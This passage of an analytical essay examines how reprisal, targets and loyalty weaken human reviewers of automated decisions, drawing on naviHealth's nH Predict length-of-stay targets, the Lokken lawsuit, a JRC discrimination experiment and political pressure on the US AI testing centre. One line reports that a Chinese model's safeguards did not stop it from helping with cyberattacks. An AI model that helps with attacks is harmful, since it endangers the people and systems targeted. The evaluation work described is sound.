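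Hamilton would let the legislature raise judges' pay, since inflation might make a salary fixed for life worthless, but not cut it. This protects judges from punishment, but they can still be tempted by the hope of a raise, and a reviewer who hopes for one isn't independent either. Hamilton opposed any power to dismiss judges for "inability", because nobody knew how to measure mental ability and attempts to do so would let personal friendships and enmities affect the decision. A modern employer can act on a grudge in much the same way by giving a troublesome reviewer a low score for "judgment".

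Hamilton was concerned with what the holder of such a power might do. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), the political philosopher Philip Pettit objects to the power itself. On his account, one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices more or less at will, whether or not he ever does. Interference includes attaching a penalty to one of her options. His example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out for or against the government but lets her speak freely at election time. The worker speaks only with the employer's permission. Likewise, a reviewer whose manager has always accepted her refusals, but could stop doing so tomorrow, refuses only with the manager's permission.

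The threshold formula accounts for reprisal only through what the reviewer expects, whereas Pettit's account concerns the power others have over her. If she trusts her manager, *R* is zero and she refuses whenever the evidence warrants it, but for Pettit she can still be dominated without being aware of it. A timid reviewer may also be afraid when nobody has any power over her. To predict this week's decisions, we need to know what the reviewer expects, but whether *R* will still be zero on the day she blocks the company's most profitable product depends on what her manager could do to her.

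Pettit's test is whether people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. This doesn't require complete insulation, since trivial penalties may not matter and social norms can sometimes restrain the powerful without a law. The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that the more basic wrong is subordination, being set beneath another person in a hierarchy. As Pettit describes Kolodny's view, subordination depends on how the people involved treat the relationship, so a superior might undo it by declining to use or endorse the power. That may be right as an account of what is wrong with hierarchy, but a manager's decision to disown a power would protect a reviewer poorly because the manager could take it up again.

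### How a wrongdoer silences a monitor

Some reviewers cannot stop a system themselves but can warn somebody who can. They face a different version of the problem, which *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models as a game with three players. A principal, such as a regulator, wants to intervene against an agent, such as a company, that misbehaves. The principal relies on a monitor, perhaps an employee, whose reports nobody can verify. The agent can credibly threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes.

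Suppose the regulator inspects the company every time the employee reports a danger, and never otherwise. Every inspection then proves to the company that the employee has reported something, so it can threaten to end his career if an inspector comes. He keeps quiet, no inspector comes, and the company never has to carry out the threat. The regulator can't tell whether he is silent because he has nothing to report or because he is afraid. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a principal, here the regulator, who responds too readily to reports shuts down communication.

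The regulator can make inspections reveal less about whether someone reported. If it inspects after 70 per cent of reports and in 20 per cent of cases without one, a report raises the chance of an inspection by 50 percentage points instead of 100. For a company that punishes after every inspection, this halves the employee's *R*. The company must also punish people who said nothing, which is expensive and gives loyal staff a grievance. Surveys that protect respondents by adding random answers work on the same principle. The drawback is that the regulator ignores 30 per cent of reports and makes some pointless inspections.

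This remedy works better for a reviewer who reports in private than for one who holds a veto. When a named reviewer refuses to sign, everybody knows who stopped the release, and random inspections elsewhere do not hide her role.

### Who stays in the job

Fear also affects who does the reviewing. Suppose half of the 1,000 cases go to reviewers for whom *R* = 0, because they have savings or strong nerves, and half to reviewers for whom *R* = 9. About 30 unsafe cases get through. If the employer then replaces the first group with people like the second, the number rises to 47, although no individual reviewer has changed her mind. The remaining staff would do just as well on tests of skill as before.

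An employer can get this result without dismissing anyone, because the job becomes harder to bear for people who take it seriously. In the example, raising *R* from 0 to 9 increases the total burden on a reviewer with *M* = 10 from about 213 to 499, counting both the mistakes that trouble her and the reprisals she risks. For an indifferent reviewer with *M* = 1, the total rises only from about 40 to 50. Gaube and colleagues count a person's tolerance for risk and sense of responsibility as part of the willingness to intervene. The indifferent reviewer lacks that sense of responsibility and is more likely to stay.

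In Dal Bó and colleagues' model, threats lower the value of public office, so the ablest candidates, who could earn more elsewhere, no longer apply. Raising salaries can attract some of them back, but at any given salary the officials are less able than they would be without threats. The model does not predict that honest people will stay away more than corruptible ones. The group making the threats offers a bribe that only just makes up for the official's scruples, so honest and corruptible officials end up equally badly off. Threats would drive out conscientious people in particular only if giving in were easier for others. That seems likely when a reviewer only has to sign, but it does not follow from the model and has to be assumed.

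### Blame for the wrong mistake

Many employers would say that they punish errors, not refusals. If the reviewer faces no penalty for a justified refusal but a penalty *W* for blocking a case that turns out to be safe, her threshold becomes (*F* + *W*) / (*M* + *F* + *W*). This never reaches 1, so she will always block a case that she is sure is unsafe. With *W* = 10, she approves about 35 of the 50 unsafe cases, compared with all 50 when every refusal carries the same penalty. Punishing honest mistakes still leads her to approve many unsafe cases because few cases are certain.

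Fear of blame can also make a reviewer block too much. If a wrong approval would end her career, which we can represent by adding 90 to *M*, she blocks anything with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being unsafe. Only about 2 unsafe cases get through, but she also blocks 411 of the 950 safe ones. If each safe case is an operation, a loan or a useful product, blocking so many is a serious harm too, and her employer will soon look for ways to avoid her review.

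How much blame a mistake carries depends largely on whether other people can see it. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a judge who jails a harmless defendant may never be criticized, because nobody can observe how the defendant would have behaved if released. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer, but one who skips a test against an algorithm's advice and misses a disease may be sued. Following the advice also makes a mistake easier to defend, as when a hiring manager has to explain a bad appointment after every indicator was positive. So when a system recommends approval, a reviewer who agrees can put some of the blame on the system, while one who overrides it has to take the blame alone.

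Professional tennis provides some evidence that people change their decisions in this way. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) studied matches in which players could challenge a line call and have a camera system, Hawk-Eye, check it in front of the crowd. Here the machine reviewed the human. Reversing a wrong "out" call was more awkward than reversing a wrong "in" call, because the "out" call had already stopped play and the umpire then had to decide whether to award the point or replay it.

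The researchers compared 109 men's tennis matches without Hawk-Eye challenges and 589 with them. For balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, the rate of wrong "in" calls was 8.6 percentage points higher when players could challenge. For balls up to 20 millimetres inside it, the rate of wrong "out" calls was 4.1 points lower. Officials thus made more of the less embarrassing mistake, though their overall accuracy near the lines did not get worse. Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, so other differences may explain part of the shift, and the estimates are less precise when limited to events observed both with and without challenges. But within matches, too, officials moved away from the type of call that Hawk-Eye had just overturned. For the first couple of years nobody used its data to grade them, so the motive was probably closer to embarrassment than to fear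 for their jobs.

Embarrassment can also lead people to reject an AI's advice. The same paper cites an experiment in which people disregarded an AI's recommendations out of concern for their image, even though nobody's opinion of them affected their pay.

After a serious accident, the reviewer may become a moral crumple zone whichever way she decided. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish uses the term for a person who had only limited control over a failure but takes the blame for it, which protects the technology's reputation. In two of Elish's cases, people were blamed for opposite reasons.

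In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Misled by other readings, the operators concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, overriding the automatic safety system. Part of the core melted. Within two weeks a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error, although managers had ignored problems with the plant's filters and the control room's design had hidden information the operators needed.

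In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after the safety driver at the wheel failed to intervene. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not to blame and that the driver might face charges. Investigators later found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly.

Elish studies how the public assigns blame after an accident and does not measure how the prospect of blame affects the next operator. If the model is right, the effect depends on which accident the operator has heard about. An operator thinking of Three Mile Island will hesitate to override a machine, while one thinking of the Arizona crash may brake when there is no hazard, and neither reaction has much to do with the evidence in the case at hand.

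Operators do not always end up as crumple zones. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press and the courts focused on the machine and its manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could not see the fault, and that the story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the cause. The person nearest the controls is more likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and highly publicised. The EDPS warns organisations against using a human reviewer to deflect accountability for a system's decisions, and a reviewer who suspects she is there for that purpose has good reason to expect a high *R* whatever she does.

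### Where independence matters little

The formula compares *R* with *M*, so a threat has little effect on a reviewer who has much more to lose from the harm itself. A pilot who takes off in an unsafe aircraft, for example, will be aboard if it crashes. If *M* is raised from 10 to 100 to represent this, a reviewer at *R* = 10 lets through about 14 unsafe cases instead of all 50, close to the 12 let through by a fearless reviewer with nothing personally at stake. US regulations also make the pilot in command the final authority on the operation of the aircraft, so the pilot has the power to refuse as well as a motive.

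Sharing the danger does not help a person understand it. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded to a stall by raising the nose when they should have lowered it. All 228 people on board died. The pilots had every reason to get it right and no employer to fear at that moment. Being close to the danger does not help either if it threatens somebody else. The safety driver in Arizona was in the car, but the person at risk was crossing the road. Most reviewers of insurance claims, job applications or AI models are even further from the danger.

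A mechanical or automatic interlock stops a dangerous action without anyone's approval, so it doesn't depend on a reviewer's courage. In normal flight, an Airbus computer overrides any pilot command that would stall the aircraft, and pressure from an airline manager can't change that. But interlocks work only under the conditions they were built for. On Air France Flight 447, this protection stopped working when the airspeed sensors iced over.

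People can also switch interlocks off. The Volvo that Uber had converted came with its own automatic braking, which was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. Elish reports that the braking would probably have stopped the car in time if it had been active. When a company relies on an interlock, the person who can refuse to have it disabled is the one whose independence matters.

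## Pressure from employers: targets, discipline and loyalty

An employer can reduce refusals without abolishing the review. Reviewers keep their titles, their access to the files and their authority to disagree, but the employer changes what happens to them when they do. Most of the methods raise *R*, the expected harm to the reviewer from refusing. The employer can set a numerical target, count every disagreement against it, and discipline the reviewer for missing it. If she must write a justification or ask a superior before departing from the output, disagreeing takes more time and draws attention to her, as it did for the advisers in Poland's job centres. If she is on a short contract, the employer can punish her by letting it expire, without giving a reason.

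Workload and loyalty can also influence reviewers without any threat. A reviewer with too many cases has too little time to find all the errors or argue about the ones she finds. A loyal reviewer may need no pressure, because she already asks herself what the company would want.

Employers often combine these methods, which makes their effects hard to separate. This happened at naviHealth, an American company where nurses and therapists worked with computer forecasts of how long elderly patients would need care.

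### The forecast and the target

Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US public insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. When a member leaves hospital after a stroke or a broken hip, the insurer often pays for rehabilitation in a nursing home and has to decide when to stop paying. naviHealth manages these stays for UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, and some of its competitors. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in May 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, Becker's reports in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

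Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news outlet, investigated naviHealth in 2023 using internal documents and staff interviews. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints their articles. The company's software, nH Predict, compares a new patient with a database of six million earlier patients and forecasts the length of the stay. A case manager, typically a nurse or therapist, ran the software, gathered the medical records, and either pressed for more care or recommended that payment stop. One of naviHealth's doctors made the final decision. Overriding the forecast meant paying for care beyond the predicted date.

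Former employees told Ross and Herman that after the takeover, managers objected when staff tried to extend a stay past the date the software had forecast, and asked whether staff who repeatedly tried to do so needed retraining. In 2021, staff in at least two states complained internally that naviHealth had stopped paying for seriously ill patients, some of whom still needed intravenous antibiotics. Several former employees thought the software was useful for judging what a patient was likely to need, but complained that managers treated its forecast as a deadline.

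In 2022 naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 3 per cent of the days the software had forecast. In 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1 per cent. Former employees said they could be disciplined, and possibly dismissed, for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

The company calculated the figure across all of a case manager's patients. If the software allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, they could stay 101, so one long stay could use up the allowance for many patients. LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes, told a Senate inquiry about a patient whom the software expected to leave after 13.2 days, although the prescription for intravenous medicine ran for another 16 days. If a typical forecast is 17 days, a case manager who approved those 16 days would need forecasts for about 94 patients to stay within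 1 per cent, unless some of the others left early. Under the 3 per cent target, she would have needed about 31.

Even a perfect reviewer would often miss such a target by chance. Suppose the forecasts are right on average, a typical forecast is 17 days, and patients' actual needs vary around the forecast with a standard deviation of 8 days (an invented figure). A case manager who lets each of 500 patients stay exactly as long as necessary would overshoot the 3 per cent target about 8 per cent of the time, and the 1 per cent target about a third of the time. To be sure of meeting either target, she would have to have some patients discharged before they were ready.

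Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, told Ross and Herman that naviHealth dismissed her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload. Another case manager had 27 patients on the day a reporter visited, and had recently had 40 in one week. Lynch's case doesn't prove that missing the target alone could get someone dismissed, but an employer that overloads its reviewers will usually have some other failing to cite when it wants to remove one.

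Managers also counted how many of each case manager's patients appealed against a denial. Lynch said her supervisor told her that too many of her patients were appealing and asked whether she was finding out why. A patient's appeal thus counted against the case manager, even if she agreed with the patient.

### Why the doctors were a weak second check

UnitedHealth's main answer is that only doctors refuse care. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that care coordinators, its name for the case managers, may approve care but not deny it. It says they refer doubtful cases to a doctor, who applies Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict.

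In principle, a patient has two chances to escape a wrong decision, since either the coordinator or the doctor can keep the payments going. But a second reviewer helps most when the two make their mistakes independently, and at naviHealth they did not work from independent information. STAT's *UnitedHealth faces class action lawsuit over algorithmic care denials* (2023) points out that the doctors were reviewing recommendations from people who were subject to the 1 per cent target. A coordinator who was afraid to press for more care would send the doctor a file that supported stopping it.

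Ross and Herman report that doctors deferred to the software even when case managers argued for more time. Staff complained that one doctor repeatedly overturned their recommendations to continue care. A supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." naviHealth responded that it trains its doctors to read every document in a case, and a senior manager said the company was unaware of the complaint.

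UnitedHealth Group and former case managers also disagree about how much power case managers had. The company says coordinators can approve further care themselves. If so, a case manager could protect a patient without asking a doctor, and had to fear only the consequences for herself. But Lynch and other former case managers said naviHealth denied most of their requests for extensions. By their account, they could only make recommendations, which makes them more like Ofqual's advisers than like reviewers with authority over the output.

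The company now has about 122 doctors and 2,000 coordinators, or one doctor for every sixteen coordinators. That can work if coordinators settle most cases themselves and refer only the hard ones. It works less well if they are reluctant to approve anything past the forecast date, because the doctors then get more cases and have less time for each.

A doctor can also sign a decision while relying on the software's forecast. In 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, the software predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. A naviHealth doctor cited that figure in asserting that she no longer qualified for care, and another insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative". One case from 2019 can't show how the doctors decide today, but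 it shows that a doctor's signature is poor evidence that the software had no influence.

It is unclear whether the doctors were also under pressure. UnitedHealth has agreed to give its opponents in court the doctors' evaluation criteria. If a poor score for long stays could harm a doctor as well as a case manager, the doctor, as second reviewer, would share the case manager's fear and add little protection. Boeing's delegated engineers, whom Boeing paid to check aircraft on the regulator's behalf, were in a similar position.

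Patients could also appeal to contractors who decide disputes for Medicare and do not work for the insurer. But a former case manager told Ross and Herman that her supervisor instructed her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that naviHealth could restart its review. She said another denial almost always followed. naviHealth said it might issue repeated denials because an obstacle to going home was gone, for example if the patient now had a wheelchair ramp, or because it disagreed with the contractor.

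In July 2022 Gloria Bent won two insurance appeals for her husband Gary, who was recovering from brain surgery, but lost a third days later. He went home with a fever, and the next day an ambulance took him back to hospital, where he spent three weeks recovering from bacterial meningitis. It is unclear whether a longer stay would have prevented the illness. But an independent reviewer offers little protection if the insurer can try again a few days after losing and needs to win only once.

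### Permission to approve care

naviHealth also restricted which patients its nurses and therapists could admit to rehabilitation in the first place. Internal documents from 2023 list groups whose requests they could not approve themselves. These included most people who lived permanently in nursing homes, people whose dementia affected their therapy, and people with wounds. Staff had to send these requests to a doctor. A current employee and a former one said that the doctors usually refused them.

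The restriction left the final decision with a human, and a more qualified one. But it stopped the people who knew the patient's file best from giving approval, and made approval slower than for other patients.

naviHealth disputed that the doctors almost always refused, though it also said that it did not know its denial rates. It defended the restriction on the ground that complex cases need a doctor's expertise. That is a reasonable policy if doctors decide such cases better than nurses do, which no published figures show. On 8 November 2023 managers abruptly told staff that they could use more discretion. The company said an internal review had found that frontline staff could handle more of the cases, and denied that growing attention from federal regulators was the reason. "You tied our hands so tight," one employee told Ross and Herman, describing the reaction among staff.

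Most of the employees who spoke to reporters asked to remain anonymous because they feared professional or legal retaliation. So did the director of a nursing facility, who did not work for naviHealth but depended on insurers for business. These interviews are good evidence that some clinicians were afraid to disagree, but they cannot show how many. The reporters interviewed at most about ten current and former employees of a company that now employs about 2,300 clinicians. Former staff may have grievances that affect how they remember events, and the most frightened current staff may never speak to a reporter. Some lawmakers have responded to such fears with bills to protect health workers who override clinical software.

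### UnitedHealth's reply and the lawsuit

UnitedHealth says nH Predict is a guide that helps families and nursing homes plan for a patient's return home, and that nobody uses it to decide coverage. It also says it is false that naviHealth gives staff incentives to use the tool to deny care. A spokesperson told Ross and Herman that the 1 per cent target was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures of performance. If a case manager missed the target, the spokesperson said, supervisors would look into the reasons and would not judge her on that figure alone.

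The company thus disputes how much the target mattered but not that it existed. UnitedHealth Group also acknowledges in its filing that coordinators use the forecast to help schedule their reviews, though it says they set the dates by their own clinical judgment. UnitedHealth's statement and the former employees' account are compatible on one point, since a case manager may have had good reason to fear departing from the software's forecast even if the software never decided a case.

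The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of doctors. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth paid for only 19 days of therapy in a nursing home, and his family then spent about $150,000 on his care until he died the following year.

The complaint also alleges that the software has an error rate of 90 per cent, a widely circulated figure. As STAT explains, this is the share of challenged denials that were reversed, and the complaint alleges that only 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure is a poor guide to how many of the other 99.8 per cent were wrongly denied care. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH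 CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, cites a federal finding that insurers reversed 97 per cent of appealed denials of nursing-home care that naviHealth had processed. That rate is strong evidence that patients who appealed were usually right to, but it doesn't show what share of all denials were wrong.

A 2024 Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The comparison can't separate the effect of the software from that of everything else that changed when naviHealth took over the work, including managers and procedures.

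In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law takes precedence over them. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. Both concern UnitedHealth's promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. A doctor who signs whatever the software suggests out of fear is still a physician making a decision, so UnitedHealth could in principle have kept the letter of that promise with a review that did not protect patients.

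The court has nevertheless treated pressure on staff as relevant. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over records going back to November 2017 on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its coordinators and the doctors who make recommendations on this care. It must also produce documents from the internal board that reviews its use of AI. The records could show whether supervisors punished staff who missed the target or, as the company says, only asked them questions. The order leaves open whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to decide coverage.

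The central allegation, that software took the place of doctors, remains unproven, and the case is not due to be ready for trial until about 6 December 2027. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set that date and gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members as a class. On 1 September 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) asked both sides to propose later dates for some of these steps. It also let UnitedHealth add a new defence, based on a doctrine that generally shields prices filed with a regulator from challenge in court. The defence matters because, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the members want compensation for overpaying for their insurance.

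### Loyalty that nobody has to demand

naviHealth put its expectations of staff in writing. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre came across a less explicit influence while testing whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes their experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking.

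The researchers had 528 members of the public play the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and received money they could return or keep, as a stand-in for a loan. The researchers then trained two kinds of AI system on the results. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality to predict applicants' performance, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" kind ignored both.

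Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times, and earned more if a chosen applicant did well. The researchers randomly assigned 460 of them to work without AI, 474 to see the fair system's recommendations, and 477 to see the generic system's. They told the professionals in the two AI groups which system they had and what it implied for discrimination.

The professionals followed the fair system no more often than the discriminatory one, and they followed neither very closely. Even when the system rated one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. But the recommendations still changed who they chose. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men. The fair system removed that preference, while the discriminatory system reversed it and also led them to discriminate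 against Italians. Their own preferences influenced their choices to the same degree in all three groups.

The finding about loyalty comes from interviews and group discussions held after the experiment, for which 13 of the professionals volunteered. They saw their role as representing their employer's point of view and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the longer report on the study, lists among its main findings that overseers often go along with an AI's biases when these fit the organisation's norms. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit behind the study, likewise writes that professionals "often prioritised company interests over fairness".

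That is a strong conclusion to draw from 13 volunteers. They described what they would do, and no employer was watching or threatening them. The experiment itself varied the AI system, not pressure from an employer, so its large sample does not support the finding about loyalty.

The interviews are still useful because they point to a loyalty to the company that a search for threats would miss. An employee may put the company first because she believes that is her job, or because she has seen a colleague punished for not doing so. In the first case, she gives less weight to harm to outsiders, which lowers *M* in the earlier formula and makes her slower to refuse even when *R* is zero. In the second, *R* is high even though nobody has threatened her. The interviews can't distinguish the two cases, which need different remedies. Protection from reprisal would help an employee who is afraid,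 but it would not change the mind of one who sincerely agrees with her employer. An employee who agrees needs clear instructions that protecting the applicant or patient is part of her job. The participants asked for more guidance on when to override.

### A target for agreement or a target for accuracy

Employers can have good reasons to limit overrides. For decades some American nursing homes increased their profits by keeping patients longer than necessary. Most patients would rather be at home, where they are also less likely to catch an infection. UnitedHealth Group notes that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control spending. If 2,000 case managers each follow their own judgment, similar patients will get different care for no good reason.

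The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports this argument. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI than they did with their own choices. When they overrode the fair system, they did so partly to favour the kinds of applicant they already preferred. An employer that never questioned an override would have protected those prejudices.

Even so, a target for agreement with the software is a poor way to prevent bad overrides. In the table below, the software handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. Overriding a wrong output corrects it, and overriding a correct one introduces an error. As in the earlier model, an error that gets through is weighted 10 and a needless override 1.

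| Reviewer | Agrees with the software | Right decisions | Software errors let through | Needless overrides | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 95% | 50 | 0 | 500 |
| Overrides 100 cases at random | 90% | 86% | 45 | 95 | 545 |
| Overrides 100 cases after checking, and finds 40 errors | 90% | 93% | 10 | 60 | 160 |
| Never makes a mistake | 95% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

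The employer is right that arbitrary overrides do harm, since the reviewer in the second row does worse than one who accepts everything. But she has the same agreement rate as the careful reviewer in the third row. Both would miss a target of 99 per cent agreement, and so would the reviewer who never makes a mistake. To meet it, she would have to let through at least 40 of the 50 errors. Robodebt's targets also rewarded staff for something other than making correct decisions.

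A target for accuracy compares the reviewer's decisions with the correct answer instead of the software's, so a perfect reviewer gets the best score. But a simple percentage of correct decisions still ranks the reviewer who accepts everything (95 per cent) above the careful one (93 per cent). When errors are rare, an employer has to count missed errors and needless overrides separately and give more weight to whichever does more harm.

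Agreement rates can still help managers decide whose work to check. If a reviewer overrides the system far more often than her colleagues, or never does, her manager has a reason to examine a sample of her cases. naviHealth says its supervisors used the 1 per cent target roughly this way. But a limit that mainly catches long stays would bring scrutiny to case managers who approve more care, not to those who approve too little.

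Measuring accuracy also requires knowing the right answer, which the software's own records may not contain. naviHealth could not point to any peer-reviewed study of the accuracy of nH Predict's forecasts. Even perfect forecasts would only have predicted when patients were likely to leave. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that people also leave nursing homes because they can't pay or because their insurance is poor. Software that learns from their stays will treat those early departures as normal. A paper published by naviHealth's parent division in 2022 reported average savings of more than 20 per cent per episode of care, but savings also don't show whether the patients were well enough to leave.

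The same difficulty arises in hiring and lending. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the discriminatory systems predicted applicants' performance correctly in about 91 to 92 per cent of cases, and the fair ones in 84.5 per cent. The researchers did not test either kind on a separate set of people, so both figures may be too high. But an employer who counted only correct predictions of performance would have chosen a discriminatory system and penalised reviewers for correcting it.

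Medicare's rules offer a better standard for nursing-home stays. Under them, coverage depends on whether this particular patient still needs daily skilled care that only a nursing home can practically provide. In 2023 the agency that runs Medicare told Ross and Herman that insurers may use software to predict a length of stay, but may not end care based on that prediction alone. A case manager who keeps a patient in care for another 16 days of intravenous treatment can be right under those rules and still miss a 1 per cent target.

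## Political pressure on reviewers who work for the state

A government can pressure its reviewers in all the ways a company can, and it can also merge their agency into another or classify their findings. Their superiors may also have promised the public a particular result, and may attack anyone who obstructs it.

| Method | Effect on the review | Legitimate reason for the same step |
|---|---|---|
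| Removing the head | The successor knows how easily the job can end | The leadership wants someone more competent, or someone who supports its policy |
| Reassigning staff | The office keeps its duties but loses the people who can carry them out | Another office needs them more |
| Changing the reporting line | Someone with a stake in the result now judges the reviewer's work | Agencies were failing to coordinate |
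| Cutting the budget | Reviewers check fewer cases, less thoroughly | The government has to save money |
| Halting publication | Outsiders can't tell whether anyone ignored a warning | The findings would help an attacker |
| Attacking reviewers in public | Their colleagues see what a refusal may cost | Officials deserve criticism when they decide badly |

An action against a reviewer rarely proves reprisal by itself, because it can have an ordinary justification. Official records or public statements usually show whether the action happened. The motive is harder to establish, and the evidence for it often comes from unnamed officials or inference.

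### The American AI testing centre

The US government tests advanced AI models through a small unit of the Commerce Department, which began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the institute would become a "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let it test models before release, for example to see how useful they would be for cyberattacks or making biological weapons. Testing is voluntary and the centre cannot block a release, so its influence depends on who hears its findings.

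In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost the post of director within days of getting it. Accounts of the reason differ. The trade news site MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted in the Hindustan Times, reports that the White House abruptly asked him to resign, and that some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's milder account, that Burns was still being hired when the department chose someone else.

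None of these accounts suggests that Burns lost the job because of a finding, and he hardly had time to make one. His removal was therefore not, strictly speaking, a reprisal for a decision. A government might also reasonably doubt whether someone should test the products of a company he recently worked for. But the next director will know that the White House can end the appointment within a week, and will have reason to think it matters which company a director is associated with.

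That could push a director toward either approval or refusal. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the Pentagon effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026, and that in June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models. A director might fear the consequences of finding fault with a favoured company's model, or of approving one from a company in disfavour. Under political pressure, approval can therefore be the riskier choice, whereas in the earlier model only refusals carried a risk of reprisal.

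Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) but gave no reason, according to Reuters (*Head of US AI safety agency resigns*). Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick in August to explain both departures. In his letter, he first says Fall resigned and later cites public reports that the White House had ousted him, but only the resignation is established. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, has been acting director since the resignation, and in November the centre still had no permanent head.

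#### The end of most published findings

In May 2026 the centre's parent institute announced that major technology companies would share unreleased models with the government for testing. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) noted that the announcement was no longer on the Commerce Department's website by 21 May. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the White House had ordered its removal. They also said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put a new executive order into effect. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together, which neither confirms nor denies the instruction.

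Some secrecy is defensible, because a detailed account of what an AI model can break into might help criminals. The order, which Trump signed on 2 June, calls for a classified process to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, supported a role for the security agencies in a letter to the White House on 26 June, but asked it to let the centre publish where possible, because open findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe models.

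The halt was partial. On 23 July NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American assessment of a Chinese model. According to The Decoder's summary, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on a test of exploiting known flaws in the Chrome browser, while the leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

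In his letter, Khanna cites reports that the centre had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, even though the administration had told it in the AI Action Plan to publish such evaluations as appropriate. This makes it less clear that the centre may publish whatever makes a foreign rival look bad. Withholding those results doesn't obviously protect any American company. Caution, or a struggle between agencies over who does the testing, could explain the decision as well as a wish to hide bad news.

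Whatever the motive, a halt to publication is especially damaging to a body that can only advise. If the centre privately warns of a dangerous model and the government does nothing, the public has no way of finding out. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had also kept its testing framework from the public since completing it in August, so outsiders can't check whether officials follow it.

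#### Closer to the White House

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior officials would move from the centre to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre.

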